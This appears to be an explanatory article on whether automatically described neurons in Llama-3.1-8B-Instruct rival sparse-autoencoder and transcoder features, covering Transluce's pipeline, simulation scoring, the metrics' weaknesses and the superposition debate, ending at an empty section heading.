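# Transluce's claim that well-described neurons rival learned dictionary features

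## Why researchers left neurons for learned features, and what Transluce claimed

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into parts that a person can understand. In a large language model, the obvious candidates are the neurons, the hidden units already in the network. From about 2023, much of the field stopped studying neurons directly and turned to "features" that a second, separately trained model extracts from the first model's activity. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce returned to neurons, publishing automatically written descriptions of all 458,752 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and arguing that such descriptions were already useful. Researchers have since disputed how well neurons compare with learned features.

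### The neuron in a gated MLP

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token position at a time. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. For Llama's "gated" MLPs, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, the Transluce post, give the activation of neuron $i$ as

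$$\phi_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z) \times (w_i^2 \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the residual stream as it enters the MLP and $w_i^1$ and $w_i^2$ are the neuron's two weight vectors. SiLU is the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic curve. It passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to a little below zero, so the first factor works roughly as a gate. The second factor is a plain dot product and can have either sign. When the gate is open and the second factor is negative, the activation is strongly negative.

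Older networks often used ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, so their neurons' activations were either zero or positive. A gated neuron's activation can also be negative, and Transluce describes the positive and negative activations separately. One Llama neuron's activation is most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest (Puget Sound, Portland) and most positive on mentions of the eastern Sierra or East Coast beer.

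The activation then scales one fixed vector, the neuron's column in the MLP's "down projection" matrix, and the MLP adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the context.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

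Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When such a neuron is active, an observer still does not know which of its meanings applies.

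The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a linear combination of neurons. This can work because most concepts are absent from most texts, so two that share neurons are seldom active together. On this view, a better description of a neuron does not help much, because each neuron holds only a small part of many different concepts.

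Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also argued that polysemanticity can appear without superposition. In their example, a model has a single on/off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors the neuron that fires on both. They concluded that building networks with cleaner neurons would not work, and that researchers had to decompose networks after training.

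Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this reading of the early evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that the field had misread its canonical examples. According to Cammarata, architectural problems and weak tools made InceptionV1's late layers look incoherent, and 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons become easy to interpret with ordinary architectural improvements and the same model size and training data. In 2023, though, most of the field, including Cammarata, accepted the case for superposition.

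### OpenAI's attempt to describe neurons

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL and to test the descriptions. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) recounts the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and picked, for each neuron, the five excerpts that contained its highest activations. GPT-4 as "explainer" received these excerpts, with an activation value beside every token, and wrote a short description. GPT-4 as "simulator" then received only the description and some unseen text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The neuron's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1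 and a worthless one scores 0.

Choi and colleagues cite an average score of 0.151. Just over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those "not very interesting". Scores were worse in later layers and in larger models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and that the neurons had little to no causal effect on the concepts named.

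An average of 0.15 might mean that neurons have no short description, or that GPT-4 wrote poor ones. OpenAI named polysemanticity as a possible limit, but also reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones and that scores rose with stronger explainers and with rounds of revision. Lee and colleagues thought both causes contributed, and showed that the layout of the prompt alone could affect the score. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, a prompt with plain excerpts followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens raised the average for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. When GPT-4 wrote them, the prompts made no significant difference.

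One of OpenAI's own experiments gave more direct evidence that the neurons were the problem. The team searched for better directions (weighted combinations of neurons) by repeatedly writing an explanation of the current direction, then adjusting the direction to fit the explanation. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of Northeastern University class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that the resulting directions in layer 10 had an average explanation score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions, because the search optimized them for that score. Still, it showed that the same layer contained directions far easier to describe than its neurons.

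### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such directions without consulting any descriptions. It is a small network that takes a vector of activations $x$ from the model under study and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes the strength of each dictionary feature as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

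and the decoder rebuilds the input as $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are weight matrices and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are bias vectors. Training minimizes $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, averaged over the data. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term charges for activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction in the space of neurons. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, as the superposition hypothesis would suggest.

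The original case for these features rests largely on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and proposed a replacement they called more monosemantic, meaning closer to one meaning per unit. They trained SAEs of several sizes on about 8 billion activation vectors and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. The neuron whose activity tracked the feature most closely responded to a mix of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small share, so someone looking only at neurons would have missed the feature.

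The team picked that example because it was easy to check, so one member also scored a random sample of units without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The rubric ran from 0 to 14 and covered the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form even a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 "quite interpretable".

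Features also did better in automated tests. Anthropic's model Claude wrote explanations and predicted activations from them, as in the OpenAI method, and its predictions were significantly better for features. Claude also used the explanations to judge which output tokens a unit would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

A gap between 0 and 12 is hard to dismiss, even with one rater and 162 units. It is less clear how far the result applies to a model like Llama, because the test model had a single layer and ReLU neurons, which can't activate both positively and negatively as neurons in a gated MLP can.

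Two details of the study matter for later comparisons. First, the rater saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activation, because the team had noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only their strongest examples. Transluce's descriptions are based on such top examples, a limitation its post acknowledges. The second detail weakens the case for features. When the team randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result, its features got a higher median score on Claude's activation test than the features from the real transformer. Many of them fired on a single token, which is very easy to describe. A high description score therefore does not establish that a unit plays any part in the model's computation.

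SAEs also have drawbacks. They reconstruct activations imperfectly. When the 4,096-feature dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. Using neurons avoids this loss because their activations are the real ones. Training an SAE also takes a lot of compute. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, on one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might take more compute than training the original model.

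It is also hard to trace how earlier SAE features produce later ones, because each feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) explored the transcoder as a remedy. An SAE reconstructs a set of activations, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP's computation with a wider layer that learns to produce the MLP's output from its input, with few units active at once.

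### What Transluce said in October 2024

When Transluce published its post, the standard view was that descriptions fit learned features well and neurons poorly. OpenAI's results had left open the possibility that poor descriptions accounted for much of the failure with neurons, and Choi and colleagues pursued it. They kept OpenAI's scheme of explainer, simulator and correlation, improved its parts, and reported scores far above 0.15, though on a different model and different data.

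Transluce's claim about SAEs was narrow. They define a feature as any function from a model's representation to the real numbers, which includes both neurons and SAE features, and they say that their methods "apply to arbitrary features". They justify choosing neurons in a single sentence of the discussion, where they write that good neuron descriptions are "useful for model-understanding tasks, without the computational overhead of training SAEs". They report no description scores for SAE features and no task on which they tried both neurons and SAE features. They leave the question of which components suit which purposes to future work.

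The evidence for "useful" came from pilot experiments with Transluce's observability interface, which lets a user look up the neurons behind a model's answer and edit them. Users found previously unknown spurious correlations behind known failures of Llama. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. Transluce suggested that superposition might be the cause, and that seeing the neurons where concepts overlap could help explain the model's errors. The claims in the 2024 post are compatible with superposition.

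Using neurons avoids the overhead of training a dictionary, but either kind of unit still has to be described. One group can also train SAEs and release them to everybody, as happened with Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Avoiding dictionary training matters most for a new model, or for someone who wants to follow a model through training and would need to refit or at least recheck the dictionary along the way.

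A later paper from Transluce and Stanford, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explicitly claimed parity in the context of circuits. It reported that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs".

### Three senses of "rival"

Neurons could match learned features in any of three ways. First, a short description could predict when a neuron fires as accurately as it would for a feature. Second, neurons could form circuits as small as those made of features. A circuit is a small set of units, with their connections, that accounts for a model's behavior on a task. The behavior should remain when researchers knock out everything else (faithfulness) and disappear when they knock out the circuit's units (completeness). Third, neurons could be as useful in practice for flagging harmful text, steering a model's answers or finding out what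 a finetuned model is hiding.

Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in another. The features of Anthropic's shuffled network were easy to describe, but researchers learned almost nothing from them about how a trained model works. A circuit of neurons might reproduce a behavior almost perfectly even though nobody can describe the neurons in it. And a "bible" neuron that fires on unrelated text will have a poor description score, but it may be what an engineer needs to see when the model brings scripture into an answer about something else.

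## How Transluce describes every neuron in a model, and how well it works

Transluce's 2024 post is mainly about how accurately a reader can predict, from a short description of a neuron, when that neuron fires. Choi and colleagues collect the texts on which each neuron is most active, have a language model write many candidate descriptions, score each one with a second model and keep the best. They also train a model on the best descriptions so that it needs fewer attempts to write a good one.

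### From exemplars to candidate descriptions

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on web text before it was trained as a chat assistant, so Transluce took exemplars from both web pages and chatbot conversations. It used all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations with chatbots, and 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt has at most 95 tokens. The first 30 tokens of a web excerpt are the standard opening of a Llama chat, so the model processes the text as if a user had sent it. Transluce split the corpus into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for final tests.

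For each neuron, the pipeline keeps the excerpts with the highest peak activation and, separately, those with the most negative activation. Each neuron gets one description for its positive activations and one for its negative activations, for a total of 917,504 descriptions.

The explainer, at first an ordinary GPT-4o-mini, reads 10 to 20 exemplars and writes a short hypothesis. Choi and colleagues suspected that the activation values in OpenAI's prompts broke up the text too much, so they put double braces around the strongly activating tokens instead, which raised the scores.

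Choi and colleagues' most effective change was to have the explainer write $k$ descriptions for each set of exemplars, varying which exemplars appeared in the prompt and which worked example came first. Scores fell when they added more worked examples to the prompt or had the explainer reason step by step. They suspect that both changes made the descriptions more alike, leaving less variety to choose from.

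Neuron 8,883 of layer 31, or L31/N8883, shows what variety can do. Its top exemplars look unrelated: a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian passage about data sets, a software bug report, and an Italian sentence about black holes and dark matter. The explainer produced these five candidates for the neuron's positive polarity:

| Candidate description, in brief | Score |
|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
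| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The excerpts share the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent, as in "ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and the Russian "набор". Most of the candidate descriptions missed this because they described topics. The five scores average 0.25, so a single attempt would probably have made this neuron look hard to describe. Keeping the better of two randomly chosen candidates would give 0.45 on average, and keeping the best of all five gives 0.86. A low score may therefore mean only that the explainer has not yet produced the right description.

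### Scoring millions of candidates

The scores again come from a simulator, which here predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10. For each neuron and polarity, it makes predictions for 25 excerpts that the explainer has not seen, consisting of the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in the second part of the corpus and five random ones. The score is a single correlation between predicted and actual activations, computed over the tokens of all 25 excerpts together. The random excerpts are meant to lower the scores of vague descriptions, which would lead the simulator to predict activity there too.

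With 25 candidates per polarity, describing the whole model requires about 23 million such scores. Prompting a large general-purpose model for each would have been too slow, so Transluce fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to output the activations directly. There were no accurate descriptions to train it on yet, so Choi and colleagues first trained a simulator on about 2,100 neurons, pairing excerpts with candidates picked at random, regardless of quality. They used it to rank the candidates for another 2,000 neurons, then trained a second simulator on the top-ranked ones. This second simulator chose the descriptions in the database.

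The same method improved the explainer. Choi and colleagues generated 50 candidate descriptions per polarity for 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write such descriptions directly from the exemplars. This is distillation, which trains a model to reproduce in one attempt the results of a process that used more computation. The database holds the best of 25 attempts by the distilled explainer.

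More attempts help, but less and less. The average score of the best description follows a power law in the number of attempts, which for a curve that levels off has the form

$$s(k) = a - b\,k^{-c}$$

where $a$ is the ceiling. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 attempts correctly predicted the results for 26 to 50. The ordinary GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 attempts to match the distilled version's best of 50, and the distilled version also has a higher ceiling. A second round of distillation, into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, added a little more.

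Calls to GPT-4o-mini for the whole database cost $15,951, and 2,891 GPU-hours of simulation cost $5,174. Together, that is about $0.046 for each of the 458,752 neurons. This total does not include collecting exemplars or training the simulator and explainer, so the first complete run cost somewhat more.

### The scores, and a comparison with a person

In the finished database, the most common scores in each layer are close to 0.5 or higher, whereas OpenAI's were mostly close to zero. Better descriptions account for only part of the difference, because when Choi and colleagues used OpenAI's format of tokens and numbers, their scores were still above OpenAI's average of 0.151. They suggest the different subject model and texts as possible reasons.

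The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again. The same dip appears with the ordinary GPT-4o-mini and with the Llama-based explainer, so it isn't specific to one explainer model. In layers 14 to 18 and layers 30 and 31, the distribution of scores within each layer has two peaks. The pipeline seems to describe one group of neurons in these layers well and another badly, so a layer's average score doesn't represent either group.

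To find out whether a person could do better, four experts wrote trial descriptions. The expert with consistently higher scores, who co-wrote the post, then described 100 random neurons in one polarity each. This annotator saw the same pool of exemplars as the explainer and could revise a description after seeing its score. Choi and colleagues chose the best human and the best automatic description on the second part of the corpus and compared them on the third. They repeated the comparison using a prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with no special training, as the simulator.

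| Simulator | Automatic | Human | Neurons where automatic won | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Prompted 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 | 0.02 |

In the workshop talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt, who co-wrote the post, calls the descriptions "at or slightly above human quality". That fairly summarizes the table, but the comparison was uneven because the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron, while the annotator made three on average, in under four minutes. Someone with a day to spend on each neuron might well do better.

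The human and automatic descriptions also covered the same 100 neurons and no learned features, so the comparison tests the describers and cannot favor either kind of unit. The two sets of scores are correlated, which suggests that some neurons are hard for anyone to describe in a sentence, or at least in one that these simulators can use.

### How far to trust a simulation score

A correlation of 0.61 accounts for about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activations on the test excerpts (0.61 squared), and one of 0.38 for about 14%. The gap between the two simulators may simply reflect the benefit of training on an unusual task, which Choi and colleagues expected. But they warn that the fine-tuned simulator, which learned from descriptions by a closely related explainer, may have picked up links between wording and activation that no person would recognize. The survey *Interpreting Language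 Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) raises the same doubt about simulation scores in general, since a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description.

An outside test that used no simulator is reassuring on this point. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested Transluce's descriptions for 2,560 neurons, 80 from each layer. For each description, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the team ran them through Llama. A description passed if the first five sentences produced a higher average activation than the other five. Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same activation data without the sampling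 and selection.

So the descriptions contain information about what activates a neuron, and a different model can use it. But this test is easy to pass, because a description can pass while being far too broad, and one with no information would pass about half the time. The extra parts of Transluce's method raised the score on this test by only about four points.

 

The neuron is extremely active on four fifths of the excerpts used to compute each score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 ways of scoring descriptions detect when a description becomes much too narrow or much too broad. Correlation passed when computed over a representative sample of data, but failed when computed over a mix of top and random excerpts, which is the kind Transluce uses.

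Suppose a neuron fires only on pets. Its top 20 excerpts are all about dogs and cats, and the five random ones probably mention no animals at all. The description "animals" then predicts the activations about as well as "pets", because no excerpt is about an animal that isn't a pet, such as a bear or a flamingo. In Transluce's pilot experiments, people who wanted to steer the model needed descriptions that also predicted the related contexts in which a neuron doesn't fire, and Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score that rewards precision.

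Mixing top and random excerpts has a second effect. A simulator can earn part of its score by telling which texts are on topic, without knowing which tokens matter. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two parts:

$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\;r_{\text{between}} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the predicted and real averages. The quantity $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that outputs each text's true average for every token scores exactly $\eta$. On 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

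Chen did not analyze Transluce's data, where the proportion of top excerpts is different, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The effect cannot fully explain the scores, because the five candidate descriptions for L31/N8883 were tested on the same excerpts and scored from 0.01 to 0.86, so the wording clearly mattered. But a description could still score 0.6 if it were good at identifying relevant texts and mediocre at predicting where in them the neuron fires.

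Scores for single units can also be unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features in two models repeatedly, drawing new random activating examples each time. Average scores held fairly steady, but the estimated share of variation in simulation scores due to lasting differences between features was indistinguishable from zero in one model and slightly negative in the other. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw were no more likely than chance to be in the top ten on the next.

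Transluce's scores look more stable than that. For 100 random neurons, the scores on the second and third parts of the corpus were highly correlated and differed by only 0.04 on average. This may be because Choi and colleagues kept each description fixed while changing the excerpts, and because they took the top excerpts from an enormous corpus, whereas van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 short sequences. The 0.04 difference is also a rough limit on how much picking the best of 25 candidates could have raised the scores by chance.

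### Monitor and the error about 9.8 and 9.11

Monitor, Transluce's observability interface, groups neurons by their descriptions and lets users strengthen or suppress a whole group. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini shortens each description, an algorithm clusters the ones with similar meanings, and GPT-4o-mini then titles each cluster. Simulation scores apply to the individual descriptions, but no step tests a title against any neuron's activity.

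Transluce's best-known demonstration concerns Llama's frequent mistake of saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor showed a cluster of neurons related to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When the user suppressed the cluster, the model answered correctly. The wrong answer alone would not have suggested a link to Bible verses, but the descriptions made these neurons easy to find.

However, a corrected answer does not prove the biblical explanation. Sandoval (2025) studied the same mistake in the same model in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* and found that it depended on the prompt's format. The model was wrong in 95% of trials with Llama's chat template, in all trials with a question-and-answer layout, and in none with a plainer layout. Copying layer 10's attention patterns from the plain prompt into the question-and-answer prompt corrected the answer every time, while replacing the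 output of that layer's MLP never did.

Sandoval's repair is also narrow. Only two of five pairs of numbers produced the mistake, and the repair worked on one of them. Both accounts can be true, because attention determines much of what neurons in later layers receive, and an error may be correctable at several points in the computation. But an explanation based on Bible verses should also account for why the layout of the question matters so much, which suppressing the neurons does not explain.

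When "bible" neurons fire on unrelated text, Choi and colleagues suspect superposition, and they hope that such misfiring will help explain the model's errors. A simpler possibility is that the labels are incomplete. They acknowledge that their descriptions cover only the strongest activations, and that the neurons that contribute most to a particular answer are often active at lower levels. A neuron labeled "Bible verses" may fit that label when it fires most strongly but respond to something broader when it fires less strongly.

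If the label is incomplete, adding exemplars from the middle of the activation range should improve it, and Choi and colleagues planned to do this. If several concepts share the neuron, a fuller description will only list them, and a user will still have to work out which one is active in a given case.

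## Are learned features easier to describe than neurons?

Transluce scored only neurons, so its results don't show whether learned features would have done better. Advocates of dictionary learning do not appear to have published a direct reply to the 2024 post, but their own comparisons of features and neurons serve as an indirect one. The most important is one that researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, released in the same month as Transluce's post.

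### SAE features against neurons

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline for describing SAE features and also ran neurons through it. For each unit, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and writes one description. The excerpts come from the whole range of the unit's activations, whereas Transluce's explainer was given only the extremes.

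The same model then uses the description in two tests. In detection, it predicts which of several excerpts contain a token that activates the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether the unit is active on them. Each test uses 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 others, so guessing scores about 0.5.

A gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, so there has to be some rule for when it counts as active. Paulo and colleagues counted only the tokens on which a neuron was among the 32 (or 256) most active in its layer, and they report that this made neurons easier to describe. The median scores still favored features by a wide margin:

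| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons, top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons, top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
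| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons, top 256 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the base version of the chat model whose neurons Transluce described. On this test, descriptions of its neurons did barely better than random descriptions.

Results from the smaller Gemma dictionary suggest that features don't win only because they are active so rarely. This dictionary has about as many features as a Gemma layer has neurons, and some 30 to 75 of them are active on a typical token, so its features are roughly as sparse as neurons under the top-32 rule. They still scored 11 points higher on both tests.

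The setup put neurons at a disadvantage in other ways, though. The paper mentions no separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, and a neuron's two polarities are often unrelated. Whether a neuron makes the top 32 also depends on how active its neighbors are, which a description of that neuron cannot cover. Each unit also got only one attempt at a description. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features at $200, a small fraction of what Transluce spent on fewer than half as many neurons. More attempts would probably have helped, but perhaps not by much. In the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Transluce's sampling and selection added only about four points, while the gap on Llama is about 25.

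### Transcoders do better still

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, put SAEs and transcoders through the same pipeline. They also proposed a "skip transcoder", which approximates an MLP layer as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The $W_{\text{skip}}$ term is a linear map from input to output, so the features don't have to reproduce the linear part of the layer's behavior.

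With 32 active features on Llama 3.2 1B, the skip transcoder scored 85.7% on fuzzing and 79.4% on detection, compared with 77.2% and 71.7% for the SAE. Replacing the real layer with the skip transcoder raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 1.0%, compared with 1.5% for the SAE. Skip transcoders also did better on Gemma 2 2B and two small Pythia models. Their descriptions stayed more accurate on weak activations, which suggests that the features' meaning is more consistent across their activation range.

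The study has no neuron scores of its own and cites the 2024 result instead. Together, the two papers imply that the best learned features outscore neurons by even more than the table shows. But a skip transcoder's features account for only part of what the layer does. The linear map accounts for the rest, and Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose leave interpreting it to future work.

### Why Transluce's 0.61 doesn't settle it

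A direct comparison of the published simulation scores gives the opposite ranking, with neurons well ahead of SAE features and about level with transcoders. Transluce's automatic neuron descriptions averaged 0.61 with its trained simulator and 0.38 with a prompted Llama 3.1 70B. With Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.29 for SAE features and between 0.42 and 0.51 for skip transcoders.

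However, the scores come from different kinds of excerpts. Transluce mixes top-activating and random excerpts, so a simulator can score partly by recognizing which texts are on topic. In the transcoder study, Paulo and colleagues used 50 activating excerpts from across the activation range, so the simulator gets no credit for recognizing the topic and has to identify the right tokens. The same description could therefore score well on the first set and badly on the second.

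The choice of exemplars changes the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "buffer". Given only the excerpts that activated it most strongly, the explainer described it as being about things that separate or protect, such as physical barriers. Given excerpts from the whole range of activations, it also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, and the score fell from 0.89 to 0.57. On average, the wider sample did slightly better.

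The choice of metric also matters. One feature, which responds to web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required recognizing whether the marked text was a link, while simulation required predicting which parts of the link would activate the feature. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation was 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing scores, but only 0.44 between simulation and detection scores. According to an EleutherAI blog post, simulation is also lenient toward broad descriptions.

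The subject models and texts differ too. A fair comparison would take neurons and features from the same model, use the same explainer and number of attempts for both, and test them on the same kinds of excerpt. Of the results so far, the table from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues comes closest to this, and it favors features.

All of these scores concern what activates a unit, which may be harder to describe than the unit's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with no simple pattern in its inputs that made the model produce words about reputation. When they scored descriptions of such effects, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on average than features with high ones. They tested only SAE features, but a neuron's effect can also be easier to describe than its inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap,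 2026) shows a Llama neuron that adds the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, while Transluce's description of its activations never mentions John.

### High scores from untrained networks

Anthropic's experiment with shuffled weights in a one-layer model had hinted that easily described features may have little to do with what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined this in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each SAE. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks were close in the larger models, but the random networks scored clearly worse in the smallest model.

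In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise at every occurrence, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that a random network can yield describable features because each word normally has a consistent input vector, and some of that consistency survives the random layers.

The random and trained networks had different kinds of features, however. Many features in the random networks were active on only one or a few distinct tokens, at every depth, while later layers of the trained networks had features that were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

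Defenders of SAEs replied that the scoring pipeline explains part of the result. The non-activating excerpts are random, so a feature that responds only to the word "nature" is trivial to score because the word appears in the activating excerpts and almost never in the others. Paulo and colleagues had already acknowledged that random excerpts cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in a particular context or to the word in general. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

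This makes the features' lead less impressive, since single-token features may account for part of it. But it doesn't strengthen the case for neurons, which scored near chance on the same lenient test.

### Neurons with one main job

In the newest work on neurons, from Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, that about 90% of neuron polarities have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, OpenAI's project found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

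Cammarata stresses that the 90% depends on what counts as a single function, especially for weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these responses as extensions of the same function. The description "the *Titanic*" would miss them in a test that samples evenly across the neuron's activation range.

Cammarata attributes such mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something adjacent, then to something adjacent to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take the letters and the phrase for an arbitrary pair, as they would be under superposition.

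The two accounts make different predictions about training. If Cammarata is right, saved copies of the model from earlier in training should show the intermediate steps. Without that check, the idea is too easy to apply, because an inventive reader can find a link between almost any two concepts. Even if "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron for a good reason, an accurate description still has to mention both, so the idea helps with description less than one might hope.

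Researchers have not settled on either account. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in Anthropic's paper *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the premise that neurons are polysemantic and that dictionary learning helps. Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream, where it is more needed, but not among the neurons, partly because compression everywhere would create too much noise.

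### What Goodfire's tests demand

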